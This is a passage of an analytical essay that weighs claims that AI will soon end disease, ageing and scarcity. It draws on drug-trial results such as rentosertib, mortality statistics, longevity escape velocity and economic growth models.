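A higher success rate would greatly increase the number of new drugs, though it wouldn't get any single drug to patients sooner. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. To launch ten times as many at today's success rate, they would have to start testing about 11,800 a year, which is more than Citeline's whole ten-year dataset contains. If 90% of drugs passed each of the four stages, about 1,200 would be enough. This is the best reason to think that AI could help even if trials stay slow. Companies would also have to start over less often after a failed ten-year attempt.

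Amodei's estimate of about one year comes from the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. A pandemic speeds up a vaccine trial because many unvaccinated volunteers soon fall ill and the difference between the groups becomes clear.

Drugs for slower diseases take longer to test, though a very effective drug would shorten those trials too. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, 1,000 people might take the drug and 1,000 a placebo. If 2% of untreated people develop the disease each year, about 20 people in the placebo group will have it after one year. If nobody in the drug group does, the drug almost certainly works. But a one-year trial can't show whether the protection lasts for ten years, or whether treatment has to begin decades before the first symptoms. Small trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect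 occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial treating 300 people will have it.

A year of testing is therefore plausible for a drug with a large and rapid effect, but hardly plausible for most drugs for chronic disease. Amodei hopes that AI will also produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people. If that works, it will save more time than faster discovery, but researchers would first have to check the new models' predictions against results from human trials.

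### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The most advanced test case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from Insilico Medicine. The company used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The disease scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it. It affects about five million people, who live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says its projects now take an average of 13 months to produce a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

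In the phase IIa trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, BiopharmaTrend reports.

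That result is promising, but the trial was very small, with only about 18 patients in each of its four groups. If individual results typically vary by 200 millilitres (an illustrative figure), the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 130 millilitres, which is larger than the 119-millilitre difference found. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports largely inconclusive results on quality of life. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. When patients stopped treatment because of side effects, the most common reasons were liver problems and diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

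The phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. This decline is a surrogate for how long they live. All 47 centres are in China, although the phase IIa researchers had called for a more diverse, international group of patients.

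The first phase III patient took the drug on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the phase IIa results came out. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if things go well, which would be in 2029 or 2030 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI found the drug quickly but has done little to shorten the later stages.

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also heads, missed its first target for human trials. In 2024 he said that its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company was preparing for the trials. By April 2026 it was still preparing, and the target had moved to the end of 2026, according to AgentScout (2026). AlphaFold's success with protein structures had therefore not yet led to an Isomorphic drug tested in people, though a year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't show that the drugs are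 bad.

The FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug as of February 2026, according to the blogger Dubach. Insilico calls its phase III trial the world's first for a drug designed with generative AI, so approval of such a drug before about 2029 looks unlikely.

In larger comparisons, drugs developed with AI have passed phase I trials more often than other drugs, but have done about the same in phase II. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that over the latest three years, 75% of drug programmes at small companies that demonstrably used AI passed phase I, far more than at similar companies without AI. Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups, and too few of the AI programmes had finished phase III to compare. The AI group was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole hadn't changed. In an earlier count in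 *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, nearly 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I but only about 40% passed phase II, roughly the historical average.

If 75% of all drugs passed phase I and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a real gain, but most drugs fail in phase II, because a well-designed molecule can't help if its target has little to do with the disease. The cancer review also cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Some of the phase I success may therefore come from choosing easier targets.

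Advocates can fairly reply that these drugs came from narrow, early tools, and that most of the programmes used AI to design molecules for known targets instead of looking for new targets. Rentosertib is a better test of what they expect from AI because nobody had previously linked its target to fibrosis, but one success in phase III would still be only one drug. Based on the drugs already in late-stage trials and past success rates, the IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70 to 80 new drugs a year over the next five years, about as many as now.

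### Treating, curing and eradicating

"Ending" a disease can mean treating, curing or eradicating it. A treatment reduces the harm while the disease remains, as the existing drugs for lung fibrosis do. A cure removes the disease from a patient, as CAR-T therapy does for some people with leukaemia. Eradication means nobody anywhere catches the disease any more. It makes sense for infections but not for cancer, because cancer can start in anyone's cells. Ending cancer would therefore mean preventing or curing it in each new generation.

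Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. They did it by vaccinating people and tracking down outbreaks, without a cure. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case was in 1977. For most of those 181 years, the world had a vaccine but no organised campaign that reached every country. Polio and Guinea worm disease remain, though each is down to fewer than 100 cases a year, by Amodei's count in 2024.

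Amodei is less confident that AI can eradicate diseases than that it can invent cures. Poverty, corruption and weak health services can keep a good drug from the people who need it, and some people will refuse it. But he argues that medicine has a better record of adoption than most technologies, because people generally use a drug once it exists. AI could also plan vaccination campaigns better, and some inventions make delivery easier. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people catch it again and need treatment each time, so a single-dose vaccine would be far simpler to deliver. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease might avoid the need to reach each patient.

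Even so, he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and that this would take a huge effort by governments, charities and AI companies. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, those countries would reach that halfway point between 2033 and 2038.

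## Whether ageing and death can be ended soon

Curing the major fatal diseases would raise life expectancy less than most people expect. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky recalls that he and his colleagues calculated the gains more than thirty years ago. A cure for cancer would add about three years, and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. Curing all the major fatal diseases together would bring life expectancy at birth to about 90.

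The gains are small because most people who die of these diseases are old. A person cured of cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart and immune system, and something else soon fails. The promise to end involuntary death therefore depends on treating ageing itself.

### How fast medicine would have to improve

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The idea comes from the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. *Escape Velocity* (2004) compares growing old to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. Weak thrust only delays the crash, but enough thrust lifts the person away from the ground.

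His exact condition concerns death rates. In the age range where most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. A simple formula for the risk at age x in year t is:

risk = A × e^(gx − dt)

Here A sets the overall level, g is how fast risk rises with age, and d is how fast medicine lowers it. After a year, a person is one year older and medicine has improved for another year, so their risk is multiplied by e^(g − d). If d is smaller than g, their risk keeps growing and the years they have left keep shrinking, but if d is larger, the years they have left increase each year.

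American data give nearly the same value for g. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports a death rate of 1,773 per 100,000 at ages 65 to 74 and 4,264 at ages 75 to 84, a 2.4-fold rise over ten years of age, or about 9% a year.

De Grey attributes ageing to seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage. He doesn't expect existing medicine to end ageing, and proposes treatments that would repair the damage instead of merely slowing it. He argues that if the first of these treatments lengthened healthy life by 30%, people who received them would gain about 20 years in which researchers could develop better ones. The next treatments would have to arrive in time and repair the damage the first ones missed. He calculates that if death rates then fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach the age of 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years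 younger than the first to reach 150.

Kurzweil expects to reach this point between 2029 and 2035. A headline in his 2024 book says that "diligent people" will do so by around 2030, according to Sarosiek's *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia* (2025). *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (Nautilus, 2024) reports that he also thinks the first person who will live to 1,000 may already have been born. De Grey was more cautious in 2004, when he wrote that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100.

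Kurzweil's date for escape velocity also comes before the technology he relies on most, since he doesn't expect nanobots to repair the body from inside until the 2030s or later. Reaching it by 2030 would have to come from drugs and other more ordinary treatments. A drug typically spends about ten years in human trials, so those treatments would already need to be well advanced.

### Why life expectancy at birth misleads

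Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling to 150 would be on trend if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. But these figures are for life expectancy at birth, which early deaths lower sharply. Suppose 10% of babies die in their first year and everyone else lives to 80. Life expectancy at birth is then about 72. Saving all the babies raises it to 80, although nobody lives past 80, and this gain can happen only once.

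Amodei acknowledges that the last century's gains in life expectancy came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing will need different methods. His comparison therefore shows that a gain of this size has happened before, but gives little reason to expect that medicine can extend old people's lives as much. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 49 years in 1900 to 78 in 2007, while gains in life expectancy at 65 were slow and probably getting slower, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*.

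Escape velocity is a claim about people who are already ageing, so the right measure is their remaining life expectancy. In 2024 American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years at birth but only 0.2 years at age 65. Fewer accidental deaths contributed most to the rise at birth (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*).

Their tables also show that a gain of 0.2 years annually is far too small to offset ageing. On average, Americans had 19.7 years left at age 65 and 16.0 at age 70, so their remaining life expectancy fell by about 0.74 years with each year of age. (It fell by less than a full year because people who reach 66 have already survived the risk of dying at 65.) To prevent that fall, medicine would have to add about 0.74 years annually at that age, and it added roughly a quarter of that.

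The fall in death rates was also well below the 10% or so that de Grey's condition requires. Rates fell by 2.0% at ages 65 to 74, 1.9% at ages 75 to 84 and 3.2% at 85 and over. Part of this decline was recovery from the pandemic, since deaths from COVID-19 fell by more than a third that year.

De Grey objects that standard life tables apply one year's death rates to a person's whole future, and so underestimate how long people will live if medicine keeps improving. He is right, but the annual fall in death rates measures that improvement directly, and the fall is still several times too slow.

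### The longest-lived countries

The best-known case against rapid life extension is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which Olshansky and three colleagues published in *Nature Aging* in 2024. They examined death rates since 1990 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, including Japan, Switzerland and Spain. They asked whether life expectancy at birth was still rising by about 0.3 years a year, a pace they call radical life extension, though it is much slower than escape velocity.

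Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io. At the death rates in these places, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys would live to 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys. Olshansky and his colleagues think survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can slow ageing, according to the German journal sportärztezeitung.

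They also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates at all ages to fall by 9.5%, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3%. The figure for men fits de Grey's condition well. If the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, cutting it by about that much gives everyone the risk of someone a year younger.

De Grey accepts the data but calls the title "appalling", because it declares medical breakthroughs implausible without giving any basis. But the paper says its limits "are not brick walls", and Olshansky considers ageing modifiable. Both men think existing medicine can't extend life much further and that a large gain would require treating ageing. They disagree about how likely such a breakthrough is, and past death rates can't settle that question.

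The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already born would live to 150. He still expects to win, but says they both always understood that this would take a breakthrough, probably by mid-century. That deadline is much later than Kurzweil's.

More recent research confirms the slowdown. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth and used six methods to forecast the deaths that haven't happened yet. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no birth year is forecast to live to 100 on average.

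Most of the slowdown comes from the young, because so few children now die that preventing more of those deaths adds little. In Switzerland, lower death rates above age 60 added 0.11 years per birth year in the earlier period and 0.09 in the later one, so progress at those ages was already slow and has hardly slowed further. Some of the methods underestimated gains when Andrade and colleagues tested them on people born between 1919 and 1938, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, improvements above age 60 would add only about 0.21 years.

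Some evidence also points against a fixed ceiling on life expectancy. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains in life expectancy roughly halved, but the regions where it was highest kept gaining about 80 days a year for men and 50 for women. Much of the slowdown elsewhere was associated with death rates between ages 55 and 74, which rose in parts of Germany and France. Social conditions may explain some of the slowdown. For example, *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* suggests that mass unemployment in Scotland in the early 1980s may have damaged people's health decades later.

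Even in the leading regions, a gain of 80 days is less than a quarter of a year. In Japan, where women have the longest life expectancy in the world, life expectancy rose by 0.20 years for women and 0.25 for men in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*. These averages are only a partial test of Kurzweil's claim, which is about "diligent people" who use the best medicine available, but they are relevant because residents of the leading regions already do better than almost everyone else.

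### Treating ageing in animals

The case for a breakthrough comes mainly from animal experiments. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Researchers have also lengthened animals' lives by removing senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and release signals that inflame the tissue around them. Eating much less lengthens life in nearly every species tested, including mice. Amodei says that some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%.

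These results show that ageing is not fixed, but the size of the effect may not carry over to people. De Grey argues that eating less gives long-lived and short-lived species about the same number of extra years, not the same percentage. One extra year would lengthen a mouse's three-year life by a third, but a human life by very little. His argument applies to diets and the drugs that imitate them, and he expects repair treatments to do much better.

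In 2004 he proposed a milestone for such treatments. Researchers would take ordinary mice of a long-lived strain, wait until two-thirds of their normal lifespan had passed, and then triple the time they had left. A mouse due to die at three would get its first treatment at two and live to five. He thought researchers would very probably manage this within ten years if they had about $100 million a year, and expected "pandemonium" when the public realised what it meant. No one had produced such mice by 2014, although his forecast assumed that funding.

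Partial cellular reprogramming now attracts more hope than any other approach. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA help determine which genes it uses, and these marks change with age. Scientists can erase enough of them to turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, but a heart cell reset this way no longer works as a heart cell and may form a tumour. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, to make the cell younger while preserving its function. It has extended the remaining lifespan of some aged animals.

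Using it throughout a human body would be much harder. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer-cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors doubt that it will let people live as long as they like. They argue that the parts of the body are so interdependent that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be exceedingly complex. A cautious first trial would treat one small organ, such as the eye, where doctors can limit the dose and watch for tumours. A successful trial would show that the organ works better, but not that the patient will live longer.

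*Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, from the advocacy site Fight Aging!, concedes that no treatment aimed at ageing is in wide use yet, so nobody knows how well the first ones will work. It argues that over several decades an industry that attacks the causes of ageing should achieve more than one that treats the symptoms. That argument is reasonable for this century, but it doesn't support a date of 2030.

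### How anyone would know that a treatment works

A trial that waits to see how long people live is very slow. According to the 2024 American life tables, half of a group of 65-year-olds would still be alive after 20 years, and half of a group of 40-year-olds after more than 43 years.

Researchers can save time by enrolling older people and comparing deaths over a few years. If 2,200 people aged 75 took a drug that cut their risk of dying by 20%, and another 2,200 took a placebo, about 13% of the first group and 16% of the second would die within five years. A trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a 20% lower risk from age 75 would add only about 1.4 years of life, and proving that a treatment lets 80-year-olds reach 130 would take 50 years.

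A biomarker, such as a blood test result, could shorten the wait if it changed soon after treatment and reliably predicted a longer life. Researchers have no accepted biomarker of this kind. Amodei guesses that one may be the most important thing missing, because it would let them test many treatments quickly.

A useful biomarker has to change when a treatment works, and the size of the change has to match the number of years gained, preferably for several different treatments. Predicting who will die isn't enough. Grey hair predicts death fairly well in a group of mixed ages, because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life. Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, are hard to interpret after reprogramming because the treatment resets those same marks. A younger reading might mean only that the marks have changed.

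AI might find better candidate biomarkers by analysing blood samples from old trials whose participants have since died. Researchers would still need at least one treatment that had already lengthened human lives, to check that a biomarker predicted the gain in lifespan.

### A life without ageing would still end

If a treatment did stop ageing, people could still die from accidents, war or murder. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a definition of "medical immortality" under which a person can't die of age or disease but can still be killed by other people or accidents.

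If everyone kept a constant 0.1% risk of dying each year, about the risk Americans now face at 27, the chance of surviving n years would be 0.999^n. The median lifespan, when that chance falls to one half, would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 690 years. The mean would be higher, at 1/0.001, or 1,000 years, because a few people would live for a very long time. About 10% would die within the first century, and 37% would still be alive after 1,000 years.

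The result depends heavily on the age at which the risk stops rising. A treatment that halted ageing without reversing it would keep a 70-year-old's risk of death at the level for age 70.

| Risk stays at the 2024 US level for | Yearly risk | Median years left | Mean years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-year-old | 0.01% | About 7,000 | About 10,000 |
| A 27-year-old | 0.1% | About 690 | 1,000 |
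| People aged 65 to 74 | 1.8% | 39 | 56 |
| People aged 85 and over | 13.8% | 5 | 7 |

For people who are already old, then, most of the benefit would have to come from rejuvenation. If the yearly risk of death stayed constant, everyone would eventually die, however small the risk was. Some people could avoid death only if the risk kept falling forever. If it started at 0.1% and fell by 1% every year, all the future risks would add up to about 10%, and roughly 90% of people would never die. But that would require a society that kept getting safer forever and never had another war or disaster.

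### Digital copies

Kurzweil expects people to back up part of their identity in the cloud, so that others could restore it in a new body after a fatal accident. He compares the mind to a picture file, which holds the same picture whether it is on a floppy disk or a USB drive.

Sarosiek objects that experience belongs to a living body, so a copy might reproduce a person's patterns of thought without being aware of anything. She cites Chalmers in support, but he thinks a machine organised like a brain would probably be conscious.

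Even a conscious copy might not be the same person. If technicians made the copy while the original was still alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still have reason to fear death. Defenders of copying reply that survival requires only that a person's memories and character continue. Asking the copy wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would remember being the original whether or not it was the same person. Chalmers is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, in which a machine takes over the brain's functions one small part at a time and there is never a second person.

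## Whether AI can end scarcity soon

The advocates also expect AI to end material scarcity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says a burst of new technology could give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. That would require output to grow far faster than it ever has, and the extra output to reach people who no longer earn a wage.

### Machines that build machines

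Companies can invest in more factories, but the supply of workers grows slowly because children take about twenty years to reach working age. This limits the output of everything that needs labour. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, companies could expand their workforce by building more machines, and only land and natural resources would be in fixed supply.

Suppose one robot takes a year to make another robot and its share of the mines, power stations and factories needed to make it. If robots did nothing else, their number would double every year, and the first million in Altman's example would become a billion in ten years. If they spent half their time making things for people, their number would grow by 50% a year and reach a billion in 17 years.

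The researchers Tom Davidson and William MacAskill call this process an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers. Robots then build more robots without human help. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom, a technology Yudkowsky once feared would arrive by 2010. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and why the argument for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One likely reason is that a second identical factory doubles output without any new idea, whereas better software needs new discoveries, which get harder to find.

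Weekly doubling of the economy is hard to believe before 2036. It would presumably need the machines of the third phase, which nobody knows how to build, and it would soon run into natural limits. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people now use (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation*). A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so an economy that doubled weekly and used energy in proportion would need all of that sunlight in about ten weeks.

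### How fast an automated economy could grow

In a paper written at Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could bring "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At that pace, output doubles every 2.6 years.

Their simplest growth model contains no new technology. People invest a fixed share of output each year in AI workers and other machines. Growth reaches 30% a year if

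cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 calculations per second. That much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. If people invest 20% of output, roughly the historical saving rate in Western countries, the right-hand side is also about $15,000, so the economy only just meets the condition.

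The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in about eight years.

The model also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial welding robots that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000, and people would have to invest 83% of output. Office work doesn't require a robot body, and mass production should make robots cheaper. But expensive robots could keep growth well below 30% for years after AI had mastered office work.

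A second model adds research, using the same ratio r that determines whether software progress speeds up. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32, far too low for research alone to sustain an acceleration. But an automated economy can also copy its machines. Growth then accelerates if r + d > 1, where doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^d. If exact copies of everything double output, d is 1 and the condition is easily met. With r at 0.32, d must be above 0.68, which means doubling the machines must raise output by at least 60%.

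Shortages of land or energy could push d below that level. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is a lot of room left to grow. Towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, so output could grow about 67-fold before they filled it, even if each unit of output needed as much built-up land as it does now. At 30% a year, that growth would take 16 years, so on these figures a shortage of land could stop an explosion but would not prevent one from starting.

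People would also have to build faster than any country has before. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world's economy to grow by about 30% a year, although AI would help with the building.

Governments could slow growth with rules such as requiring human supervision of AI in courts or hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last when breaking them is so profitable. They note that during the Industrial Revolution England banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated the bans. But England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners, not to restrict its use at home. Rules about who may practise medicine have lasted a long time even though many people would profit from breaking them.

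Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all jobs, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Their estimate assumes the hardest step, building such AI, and covers the whole period to 2100, so it gives little support to a date in the 2030s.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

If AI can do only some jobs, Baumol's cost disease limits growth. Sectors that don't become more productive get relatively more expensive, and often take a growing share of spending. Playing a string quartet, for example, takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But the players' wages have risen, because otherwise they would leave for industries where machines have made workers more productive. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

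In a simple example, half of 100 workers make goods and half care for people. Each produces one unit, and everyone wants equal amounts of both. Machines then make the goods workers ten times as productive. About nine workers can now make 91 units of goods, while the other 91 provide 91 units of care. Output of each has risen by 82%, but care now takes up 91% of the work and the spending. If goods workers become a hundred times as productive instead, output of each rises by 98%. Better machines for making goods can never more than double output, because 100 workers can provide at most 100 units of care.

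Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy with tasks as weak links, meaning that every task is essential and the slowest ones limit the whole. They find that machines have improved at any given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Most growth therefore came from handing more tasks to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

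This partly supports the advocates, because it suggests that automation has driven most modern growth. But it also shows that making machines better at what they already do achieves little by itself. Jones illustrates the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation) extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which one. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

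Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues much as it has across American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes aren't realistic, but they show that growth in this model is explosive.

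Even the fast simulation doesn't reach post-scarcity by 2036. Incomes would roughly double during the 2030s, an extraordinary gain that would still leave most of the world far from rich. The fast simulation also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, which is about twice the rate in the slow one and faster than the American economy has been growing.

The estimates are rough, and Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they describe as "heroic". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that automation will come much earlier than Jones assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

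### Where the growth models disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic models have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply. If AI supplies as much as anyone could want of everything else, and workers move to the tasks that remain, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the total gain can be written as:

output is multiplied by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, as in the example of goods and care, it can't make up for it at all, and the formula gives a doubling when half the tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, taken from estimates of how easily machines replace workers, a slightly different quantity.

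| Share of tasks AI can't do | Gain in output if σ = 0.3 | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 7 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 3% | 150 times | 1,100 times |

Even with Jones and Tonetti's lower value, output could grow enormously once AI did 90% of tasks or more. Weak links therefore delay most of the abundance until few tasks are left for people, but don't rule it out. Whether the growth would be explosive depends on the speed of automation. A 27-fold gain is 39% a year if it takes ten years, but only 7% a year if it takes fifty.

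The table also overstates AI's potential, because it assumes unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers as capable as people, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce. Companies have bought many chips since then, but AI labour will still be limited as long as chips are scarce.

Jones and Tonetti's slow future seems a reasonable guide if AI keeps taking over tasks one at a time, as earlier machines did. It fits poorly with AGI, as Bayesian Investor's strong objection points out. But AGI may arrive without capable, affordable robots, and many essential tasks are physical. If intellectual work becomes almost free while construction, nursing and repairs still need people, the economy would resemble the example of goods and care.

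The lowest well-known estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures that year and put the gain at 0.7 points a year. Both estimates predate the coding agents that companies now use, so Acemoglu's in particular may be too low. But even Aghion and Bunel's figure would only raise growth from, say, 2% to 2.7%, so output would double in 26 years instead of 35.

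### What the economic data show

In 2021 the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asked whether information technology was about to push growth past a threshold, after which it would keep rising rapidly. He looked for signs that this had begun and concluded that "the economic singularity is not near", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

Some of his tests look at how income is split between workers and the owners of capital, such as machines. If machines can readily replace workers, companies use so many more machines as the technology improves that capital's share rises. If machines can't replace workers, cheaper machines leave a larger share for wages, as in Baumol's cost disease. A rising share for capital should therefore be an early sign of an economy that no longer depends on labour.

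The Stanford lab now updates the exercise every month. It uses three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, including interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. It asks how unusual each figure would be if nothing had changed since 2010. A figure in the top 20% of the expected range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

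| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour and in overall efficiency; energy consumption; two measures of how far machines produce goods without labour |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

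Six of the 12 indicators look mild or strong, compared with about two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed. But the lab says the two strong ones continue long upward trends that began before modern AI. The test deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, so these two aren't good evidence that AI has changed anything. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

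The share of American business income that goes to labour fell earlier this century, and many people expect AI to push it down further. Haver Analytics, a data company, concludes from figures up to the first quarter of 2026 that this hasn't happened yet.

The tracker also contains the most direct test of an industrial explosion. For each industry, the Stanford lab calculates the share of every dollar spent that goes to capital instead of labour across the whole supply chain. If robots built robots from mine to factory, the share would be 100%. In electronics, it has stayed flat or fallen slightly. The highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. As of July, then, machines weren't getting closer to reproducing without human labour. Growth in electricity generation was slightly above its historical average, while growth in total energy use was normal. An economy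 in the early stages of an industrial explosion should be using much more of both.

Productivity is harder to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He argues that the economy kept growing at a healthy pace even though employers added only 181,000 jobs, revised down from 584,000. He thinks companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

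The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives the opposite reading, citing Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to output even if it is never put to good use. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero excluding the effect of such investment. Tighter immigration policy also removed many workers from less productive jobs such as farm work, which raises average productivity without making anyone more productive.

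The second reading seems more likely for 2025, since Brynjolfsson's own lab still saw no break in productivity growth the following July. But the dispute hardly affects the advocates' case for post-scarcity, because neither side claims to have measured growth anywhere near the rates in that case.

Companies are betting that this will change. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much for 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The paper argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending. In its model, a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment. That figure reflects what companies hope will happen in one sector.

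### What abundance can't make plentiful

Suppose the growth does come. It would affect different kinds of scarcity in different ways.

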